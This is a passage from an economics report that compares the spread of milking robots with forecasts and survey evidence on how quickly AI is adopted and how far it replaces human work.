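Staffing changes also varied among the large American farms that Lage and colleagues surveyed. About two thirds reported at least 10 percent fewer full-time employees, but 35 percent of farms had to hire people with different skills.

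### What stated reasons can prove

Farmers who buy robots and farmers who refuse them may want the same things but face different costs, even though buyers mention their working lives and refusers mention money. Suppose two farmers would each pay $10,000 a year for an easier life, and a robot would cost one of them $5,000 a year in lost profit and the other $15,000. The first buys it and tells a researcher that it was for the work environment. The second doesn't, and says that robots are too expensive.

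A reason that nearly every buyer gives, such as a better work environment, can't explain why other farmers didn't buy. Bergman and Rabinowicz also warn that owners may remember their reasons differently depending on how well the robot worked for them.

Surveys are better evidence that owners can be satisfied without higher profit. Most Swedish owners who thought they had lost money would still recommend a robot, and they probably weren't just justifying the purchase, since they could have done that by claiming a profit.

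Farmers' plans are weaker evidence than their purchases. About 82 farmers in California and Wisconsin were considering a robot in 2024. Asking them again once their parlours need replacing would show which of their reasons led them to buy one.

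## Whether forecasts of AI's effect on work include adoption lags

A forecast of AI's effect on work depends on what AI will be able to do and how soon employers will use it. In 1992, someone could have correctly predicted what milking robots would be able to do and still been wrong by decades about when farmers would use them widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three factors that will determine how far AI disrupts work: how capable AI becomes, how quickly it becomes so, and how quickly it is adopted.

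Some forecasters leave adoption out and say so. Others assume AI will spread at the rate computers or electricity did, or work out where AI is cheaper than a worker. A few expect AI to speed up its own adoption.

### Exposure without a date

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey's institute, the Oxford Martin School (2019), describes it as the first study to quantify that risk. Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations by how much they rely on creativity, social intelligence, and perceiving and handling objects, all of which were hard to automate. They wrote that the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" (quoted in Naked Capitalism, *Technology Displacing Jobs*).

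Later accounts treated this loose guess as a deadline. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review, gives the prediction as 47 percent "in the next 10 to 20 years". The review criticizes the subjective way in which the study labelled some occupations fully automatable. It also checks the ratings against changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. Five years is too short for this test to distinguish a wrong rating from slow adoption. A similar check on milking robots in 1997 would have found almost no effect anywhere.

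*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for around 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19 percent. These figures measure exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, and aren't tied to any date.

Newer studies give the same warning. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from their jobs, states that its results document capabilities "rather than actual AI adoption". The same discussion raises the possibility of substantial disruption soon, which would require fast adoption as well as capability. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to predict AI's effect on labour, states that "capability does not imply adoption". Anyone who uses an exposure figure to forecast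 job losses by a certain year has to add an estimate of the adoption lag.

### What employers would pay for

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, went a step further and compared costs. They identified 420 tasks that computer vision, software that interprets images, might take over. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate the work had to be, estimated what software of that accuracy would cost, and assumed that a firm would automate if

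cost of the system over five years < pay for the task over five years

The study's example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 over five years at a 5 percent discount rate. Even the cheapest system the study considered, with free data and free computing, would cost about $720,000 over the same period, so twelve such bakeries would have to share it to recover the cost. The bakery's problem is a more severe version of the one facing a farmer with 40 cows who must buy a whole robot.

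At the prices of the time, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that accounted for 23 percent of the pay for such tasks. If one system could serve everyone in the country who did a given task, the share would be 88 percent. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because firms resist change and selling to thousands of them is expensive.

The 23 percent estimate isn't tied to a date either. If the cost of systems fell by half every year, the share would reach 50 percent in 2026. If it fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below 50 percent in 2042. To estimate job losses, Svanberg and colleagues assumed that firms automate a task in the same year that automation becomes cheaper, so their model has an adoption threshold but no replacement cycle. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of them predict a burst of automation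 where AI is already cost-effective, followed by a slower roll-out as costs fall.

In a newer model from the same MIT group, firms can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). This is often cheapest, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. Within single firms, the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating is about 11 percent, half the earlier figure. Even with systems shared across the economy, vision software would be worth using for less than 4 percent of all American pay. The group expects the share to be considerably larger once language models are included.

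### One figure of 23 percent, read four ways

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23 percent in a 2024 forecast that many others have copied. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets it beside 13 other forecasts and lists what each assumes. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those worth automating, the labour cost saved on each, and labour's share of total costs:

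0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

This is the increase over ten years in total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu took the 23 percent as the share of exposed tasks that firms would automate within ten years. In the original study, it was the share of vision tasks that would have been cost-effective to automate immediately. The share may well be higher for language models, since Svanberg and colleagues note that they are easier to adapt to new uses and that text is cheaper to collect than images. The ten-year lag in Acemoglu's forecast is therefore based on neither a cost projection nor the history of an older technology.

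Other forecasts have used the same adoption rate over different periods. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, applies Acemoglu's method to 31 countries and uses regressions to predict adoption in each. Cunningham lists an adoption rate of 23 percent among its main assumptions, but over five years rather than ten. The paper forecasts a productivity gain of about 1 percent in five years, and estimates that the gain could be over 30 percent smaller if regulation halved exposure to AI in the work it covers.

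*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025) assumes that firms will "eventually" automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, and multiplies that share by a separate adoption rate to get the timing. So different forecasters apply the same 23 percent to today, to five or ten years from now, or to the distant future. Because the formula is a product, taking twice as long to reach 23 percent would halve the yearly effect.

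*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) drops the term altogether, on the grounds that running AI costs very little compared with professional wages. Its forecast is 20 percent over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 20%

Dropping the 23 percent makes the estimate 4.3 times larger. The rest of the difference comes from using a productivity effect of 175 percent instead of a labour saving of 27 percent. If that effect means 175 percent more output per hour, the labour saved on each task is only 64 percent, and the formula gives about 7 percent. Either way, the paper assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task within ten years. Cheap computing alone doesn't justify that assumption, since the bakery's system would be too expensive even if computing were free.

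### Adoption rates from older technologies

Arnon's forecast, made for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, has the most explicit lag. Arnon bases the lag on the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each reached the mass market, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed. Arnon assumes that AI will follow a similar path from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and projects that it will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

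Those curves measure adoption more than the replacement of human work. The figure for cloud computing includes everyone employed by a firm that uses it. For smartphones, a whole industry counts as an adopter once 2 percent of its job advertisements mention them. Applied to milking, such a measure would include every cow on a farm with a robot, even those that people still milk. The curves therefore probably overstate how quickly the technologies took over work from people.

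Arnon also starts with 40 percent of the economy exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Arnon included tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of, while Acemoglu left them out. Including them affects the forecast as much as doubling the adoption rate would.

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years "following widespread business adoption". According to Cunningham, its economists noted that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, once around half of businesses had adopted the technology. The forecast therefore allows for a long adoption lag, but no one knows when that lag will end and the ten years will begin.

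People who reuse the Goldman Sachs forecast often leave out this condition. The Bank for International Settlements, drawing partly on Goldman Sachs, assumed 1.5 points a year for "the next decade". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs's estimate that widespread adoption could "eventually" raise world output by 7 percent, and uses it to build a scenario in which growth departs from its historical trend after 2025.

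Similarly, Aghion and Bunel (2024) calculate that if AI has an effect like that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points a year from 2024. Their estimate uses the size of the electricity boom but leaves out the delay before it. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, as Cunningham's summary of their work also mentions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes adoption rates in its forecasts, and has raised those forecasts. In 2024 its economists expected AI to add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. In 2025 they forecast 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50 percent less for several other large economies, partly because they assumed slower adoption there. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the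 consultancy McKinsey in which adoption ranges from 4 to 55 percent, a range so wide that the forecast depends largely on the adoption rate assumed.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses a logistic curve, the S-shape that adoption often follows:

adoption share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint)))

A larger k means faster adoption, and going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes 4.4 ÷ k years. Fitting the curve to nine years of McKinsey survey data on AI use in firms gave a k of 0.25, or about 18 years. For the fastest regions, the forecast instead assumes a k of 0.85, or about five years. The paper's reason is that the survey covers all kinds of AI, while agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) should spread faster. That may be right, but the five years are an assumption, and the only curve fitted to adoption across firms gives about 18. Among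 Norwegian dairy farms, k was about 0.18 from 2014 to 2020, which would mean about 25 years.

### Models in which AI speeds its own spread

Growth models give the most dramatic results. *GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in computing makes automation possible, and how the resulting growth pays for more investment. Cunningham reports that, with the default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035 and most tasks are automated within two decades. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's lead developers, does not expect growth that fast so soon.

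*GATE* includes a lag, because capital takes time to build up and the model has adjustment costs. But in the model a single planner decides how much to invest, and according to Cunningham the best choice for 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, many times what companies spent on AI. Real investors hold back because they don't know whether the investment will pay, as does a farmer who waits to see a neighbour's results with a milking robot.

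In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, tasks vary in complexity, and machines can do a task once they reach its level. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year if machines can do every task within 20 years. A faster version uses five years. Both periods are assumptions, so the model can be used to study the effects of full automation but not to predict when it will happen.

The argument for a short adoption lag relies on feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI that does part of the world's mental work speeds up the adoption of more AI. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) also relies on feedback, starting with AI that speeds up AI research. Feedback could shorten the time until AI is capable and cheap, but it would shorten the adoption lag only if it also led customers to reorganise their work faster.

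### Surveys of economists and AI researchers

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated AI's capabilities from its adoption more carefully than most. They asked respondents for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that these scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or technical integration could delay adoption. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

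The 69 economists in the final sample gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their median forecast for growth was only 2.5 percent a year. They gave adoption lags as one reason, along with an ageing population, likely policy responses and possible infrastructure bottlenecks.

In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people by 2030, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Even so, the economists expected the economy to grow by only about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. They expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. They must have assumed a very long adoption lag, many new jobs for people, or both. Their answers don't show which, because the questions covered growth and employment but not how many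 firms would use AI.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, better evidence on adoption would settle more of the dispute than better evidence on capability. But their sample was small and self-selected, with only 90 economists completing a survey that took eight hours on average.

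In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which an earlier survey had put at 2164 (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports both dates). Both questions asked when machines would be able to do the work, so the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 are not an adoption lag. One question was about tasks and the other about whole occupations, and this difference in wording alone seems to have moved the answer by decades.

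The table lists the main forecasts by the lag each assumes.

| Forecast | Lag assumed | Source of the lag | How far the result depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | "Perhaps a decade or two" | A guess | Entirely, if read as jobs lost |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | None given | – | Entirely, if read as jobs lost |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Ten years of gains after widespread adoption, which is undated | Electric motors and computers | It sets the starting date |
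| Svanberg and colleagues (2024) | None once AI is cheaper | Falling system costs | Half of vision pay in 2026, or after 2042 |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 23% of exposed tasks in 10 years | A share that already paid in the original study | In direct proportion |
| Misch and colleagues (2025) | 23% in 5 years | The same share, with regressions by country | In direct proportion |
| OECD (2025) | Varies by country | Assumed adoption rates | Part of a gap of up to 50% between countries |
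| Arnon (2025) | 40–50% of workers after 10 years | Computers, internet, smartphones, cloud | About 40% of the gain by 2035 |
| *GATE* (2025) | Most tasks within 20 years | Time and cost of building capital | It sets the date of fast growth |
| *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) | About 5 years from 10% to 90% in the fastest regions | Chosen by judgement | About 18 years at the fitted rate |
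| Karger and colleagues (2026) | No figure | Experts' judgement | Can't be separated from new jobs |

### Forecasting milking robots from 1992

Milking robots offer a test of these methods, because the outcome is known. An exposure study in 1992 would have marked about a third of dairy labour, the part spent on milking, as automatable. By the Wageningen estimate, a robot saves 15 percent of all labour, or roughly 45 percent of the milking work. Multiplying by the share of cows that robots milk in Norway, and by the share of American milk from farms with robots, gives the labour saved nationally:

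Norway, 2025: 33% × 45% × 68% = 10%

United States, 2021: 33% × 45% × 6% = 0.9%

The exposure figure is more than three times the Norwegian result and about 37 times the American one. It would also have been the same for both countries, although Norway's result was 11 times America's.

The saving on each farm is uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation with de Koning's lower estimate and with Cabrera's budget, in which robots cut milking labour by 87.5 percent.

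| Labour saved on a farm with robots | Norway, 2025 | United States, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (de Koning) | 7% | 0.6% |
| 15% (Wageningen University & Research) | 10% | 0.9% |
| 29% (Cabrera) | 20% | 1.8% |

Even the highest figures are well below a third. They are approximate, because farms without robots may need more or less labour per cow than farms with them. They also measure labour per cow, and many farmers used the saved hours to keep more cows.

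The exposure figure depends on how much of a job AI must affect for the job to count. Under the scheme of Eloundou and colleagues, a dairy farmer who spends a third of the day milking would be among the workers with at least 10 percent of their tasks affected, but not among those with at least half. Arnon, who counts a job as exposed only if AI could do at least half of it, would have left the farmer out. A hired milker on a large American dairy would have counted as almost fully exposed, yet these dairies mostly kept their milkers, while Norwegian family farmers bought robots.

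Acemoglu's formula would have predicted, for 2002,

33% × 23% × 45% = 3.4%

of dairy labour saved. That was too high for both countries, since Norway's first robot began milking only in 2000 and American farms had hardly any. As a forecast for the 2020s, it would have been a third of the Norwegian figure and almost four times the American one. A single adoption rate can't fit both.

A forecast based on an adoption curve depends on which older technology the forecaster picks. Milking machines came to milk about 40 percent of American cows in roughly a decade, a pace much like that of Arnon's computers. On that pattern, robots would have milked close to half the cows by the early 2000s. Parlours, which required construction, took 43 years to reach 38 percent of American farms. That pace is much closer to how robots spread in the Netherlands, but still far faster than they spread in the United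 States. A forecaster who asked whether robots required construction would have had a reason to choose the parlour.

Milking robots don't help design or sell the next robot, so they lack the feedback in *GATE*. We therefore can't learn from their history whether such feedback would shorten the adoption lag for AI.

Svanberg and colleagues' method, which compares the cost of a machine with the wages it saves, would have done best at predicting which farms would buy milking robots. At recent wages and prices, robots pay for themselves on midsized American farms but not on very small or very large ones, and midsized farms have the highest adoption rate. The method would have predicted timing badly, because it assumes that farmers buy robots in the year they become worthwhile. In Hyde and Engel's 2002 simulation, a robot was already worth more than its price to an American farm with 60 cows,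 before the cost of any building work. If such farmers had bought as the method assumes, robots would have been common by 2003, but only 1 percent of American dairy farms had them in 2016.

Adding a replacement cycle makes the forecast more accurate, but it still predicts faster adoption than occurred. If farmers replace 5 percent of milking systems a year, and every farmer who would profit from a robot buys one at that point, half of those farmers have one after about 14 years. That would have been 2016, so for most American farms the robot can't have been as good a purchase as the simulation suggested. The most likely reasons are building costs, cheap labour and doubts about how long a robot would last. A forecaster in 1992 could have asked about all three, and could have estimated the replacement rate from the number of parlours sold each year.

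## Data on how AI is spreading

In early October 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In other recent surveys, the share of firms or workers ranged from 16 to almost 90 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different things as adoption. Access means that an employer provides or allows AI at work. Any use can be a single question to a chatbot. Intensity is the share of working hours that involve AI, and substitution is the human work that AI replaces. A forecast of job losses requires figures for substitution, which are the hardest to find.

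### How many businesses use AI?

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Milking robots spread less than half as fast among Norwegian farms between 2014 and 2020, by about 3 percentage points a year. But a firm can count as an AI user if it uses AI for only one minor task, while a robot on a Norwegian farm usually milks the whole herd.

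The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that adoption by that measure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then asked whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that the figure for manufacturing more than doubled.

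In November 2025, The Economist used the old question to estimate AI use at 11 percent, weighted by employment, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the new question and reports 32 percent for that winter.

In October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its surveys to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new name gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change seems to have made little difference.

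### Large firms and small ones

Large firms use AI more than small ones, and they employ most workers. The table combines Willison's averages of six Census surveys with Allen's figures on the size of American firms.

| Employees | Firms using AI, July–October 2026 | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | about 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
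| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Multiplying each rate of use by the share of employment gives the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI:

0.266 × 23% + 0.076 × 27.9% + 0.097 × 33.5% + 0.562 × 40.7% = about 34%

The true figure is probably higher, because the very largest firms use AI more than others in the top class.

Weighting explains little of the biggest disagreement, though. In November 2025 the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, found that 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms using AI, 60 points above the Census figure of 18 percent. Allen attributes much of this gap to the different treatment of large firms, and TechInformed repeats the explanation, but weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points.

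The rest must have other causes. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may still think only of substantial uses, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. Firms also seem to miss some of their staff's use of AI. In the same month, 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, while by the Census count only 32 percent worked at firms that used AI of any kind.

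Other popular figures come from unusual groups of firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census with two of these figures. Ramp, a payments company, counts the businesses in its own transaction data that paid for AI in a given month. McKinsey, a consultancy, asks people whether their organisation uses AI regularly, and 36 percent of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

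| What the estimate counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | Published 2026 | 69% |
| American workers at firms whose executives report use | November 2025 | 78% |
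| People who say their organisation uses AI regularly (McKinsey) | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

In the European Union, 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier and 7.7 percent in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives the highest and lowest national rates from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency: 42 percent in Denmark, 37.8 in Finland and 35 in Sweden, but 8.5 in Bulgaria, 8.4 in Poland and 5.2 in Romania. Germany's rate was 26 percent, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). Among German firms with 10 to 49 employees it was 23 percent, and the highest rate for any size class was 57 percent. These figures are not weighted by employment, so the share of Europeans who work at a firm that uses AI must be considerably higher than 20 percent.

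### Workers and their hours

In surveys of workers, the numbers fall quickly as the questions move from access to time saved. The first four rows below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American employees in August 2026. The other rows are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

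| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees whose organisation has integrated AI | 49% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% |
| Working hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% |

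Generative AI has gained users faster than the older technologies in Arnon's forecast. Those technologies took ten years to reach 40 to 50 percent of workers, while generative AI came close to that range less than four years after ChatGPT launched.

AI has spread much less when measured by hours of use. If people who used AI in a given week work average hours, they used it for 16 percent of their working time (6.3 ÷ 39.2) and saved 5.6 percent (2.2 ÷ 39.2), or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings from a government household survey: 25 percent of the past week's users had saved less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, and 15 percent three to four. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

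All of these savings are workers' own estimates, and Canadian farmers' impressions of their milk yields show how unreliable such estimates can be. The estimated savings are growing, however. In the third quarter of 2024, they were 1.6 percent of working hours by the same measure.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the survey behind the hours figures to ask people which of their job's ten most important tasks they did and which they did with AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent used it in only one in six. No single task had an AI use rate above 70 percent. People with the same job and the same task therefore often differ in whether they use AI.

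The exposure scores behind many forecasts accounted for 5 to 53 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, and workers with a lot of autonomy often used it more.

AI companies have more detailed records of use, but these are hard to relate to jobs. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by work task and by whether the AI does the task or helps a person with it. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. One reason is that the software that sorts conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. It classifies more than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats as editing documents, a task officially listed for jobs held by only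 2.4 percent of workers. This category includes both a lawyer's chat about polishing a contract and a scientist's about polishing a paper. The records also don't cover people who don't use AI.

### Tasks taken over from employees

The most direct evidence on whether AI takes over employees' tasks comes from extra questions the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 percent of those contacted. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it supported work an employee already did, 11 percent said it did something nobody had done before, and 10 percent said it did a task an employee used to do.

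Bonney and colleagues report from the same survey that 66 percent of firms used AI only to support employees' work. The figures are compatible if the 66 percent excludes firms that reported no effect on tasks, which would be about half of all users.

At the time, 18 percent of firms used AI, so the share of all firms in which it had taken over an employee's task was

18% × 10% = 1.8%

Of these firms, 71 percent said that AI had taken over a small number of tasks, and 7.1 percent said a large number. That 7.1 percent is about one in 800 of all American firms. Two years earlier, only 2.4 percent of firms where AI had replaced tasks said a large number, so AI is taking over more tasks within such firms, but from a very low level.

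Over six months, 2.3 percent of firms reported that AI had increased their number of employees, 2.0 percent reported that it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Tabarrok notes that weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result. The survey could miss part of the effect, because a firm that lets AI take over some tasks and leaves a vacancy unfilled might still report no change.

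Workers report more substitution of AI for human work than firms do. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that one in five delegate work to AI, but cautioned that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone loses a job.

Executives expect AI to have larger effects soon. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce jobs by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase in jobs. American firms have recently been good at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, just over 20 percent said in late 2025 that they expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were. They have no comparable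 record of predicting AI's effect on how many people they employ.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has the European Union's highest share of firms using AI, and its government keeps monthly records of every employee's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links these records to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers.

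Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024, chatbots had not changed users' earnings or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, and the result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

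They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, and found no difference in employment, hiring or departures. This second comparison probably understates any effect, because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots for work even where their employer didn't encourage it. Both comparisons also miss effects that reach everyone, such as firms with AI winning customers from firms without it.

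Eighty-five percent of the Danish users said they spent the time that chatbots saved on other tasks, much as Australian farmers did with the hours that milking robots saved. This may be why so many workers report saving time while so few executives report higher productivity. An extra hour spent on a less urgent task adds less output than the average hour, and in many office jobs nobody measures that output.

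### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI may already be reducing employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and compared the top two fifths with the rest.

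Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10 percent:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. In the data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

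Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the case for AI as the cause is flawed. Others point to interest rates, which rose steeply in the same period and may have hit the same occupations. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. It persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

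But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list several weaknesses of their evidence in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the latest revision. Exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT existed. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the details of the method. They describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

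The Danish records allow a more direct test, because they show which workplaces promoted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect this to happen first at workplaces that use it. But firms without chatbots might also have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, and the Danish data end 18 months before the American data. On present evidence, the decline among young workers in exposed occupations is clear, but AI may have caused anywhere from very little to most of it.

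### What holds firms back

Many firms see no use for AI. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason firms gave for not using it was that it didn't apply to their business, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), an earlier paper from the bureau's researchers. Some of those firms have probably changed their minds, because the share of firms using AI has grown so much.

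Legal risk and lack of skills are plausible obstacles, but the evidence for them is indirect. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than expected because they have modest technical skills or must follow rules on privacy and compliance. Liability may also reduce use in jobs that involve care or safety. These are possible explanations for the gap between predicted and actual use, but the survey didn't test them.

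Researchers have better data on support from employers. In Danish workplaces without any AI policy, 41 percent of workers had used chatbots for work. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, provided its own and offered training, 93 percent had. Daily use was about 7 percent without such initiatives and 28 percent with all three. In the United States, Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it several times a week. Only 26 percent of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Employers may promote AI most where it is most useful, so encouragement may not explain all of the difference in use.

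Learning to use AI also takes time. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied it to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs included one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. This suggests that getting started takes the most effort, and that people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience.

AI's unreliability and the need to integrate it create extra work. Among the new tasks that chatbots had created for Danish workers, about 35 percent involved checking AI's output or compliance with rules, and 26 percent involved fitting the tools into the way people work.

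Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of American firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to do so, while 15 percent had trained staff and another 15 percent had built new workflows. Few farmers could install a milking robot without reorganising the farm, which helps explain why AI has spread faster. But Bonney and colleagues found that reductions in employment were more common at firms that used AI in many business functions and had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and reductions in employment. The correlation doesn't prove that reorganising causes job losses, but it is consistent with the idea that firms can start using AI quickly and still need years to replace much human work with it.

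### A billion users

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. So many people could not have started using AI if it were expensive or hard to try. Farmers never had anything like a free version of a milking robot that they could test for ten minutes.

The number of users reveals almost nothing about substitution, because it includes students, pensioners and people who ask for recipes. If all 1.2 billion had full-time jobs and saved as much working time as American users say they do, the savings would equal the hours of

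1.2 billion × 5.6% = about 67 million full-time workers

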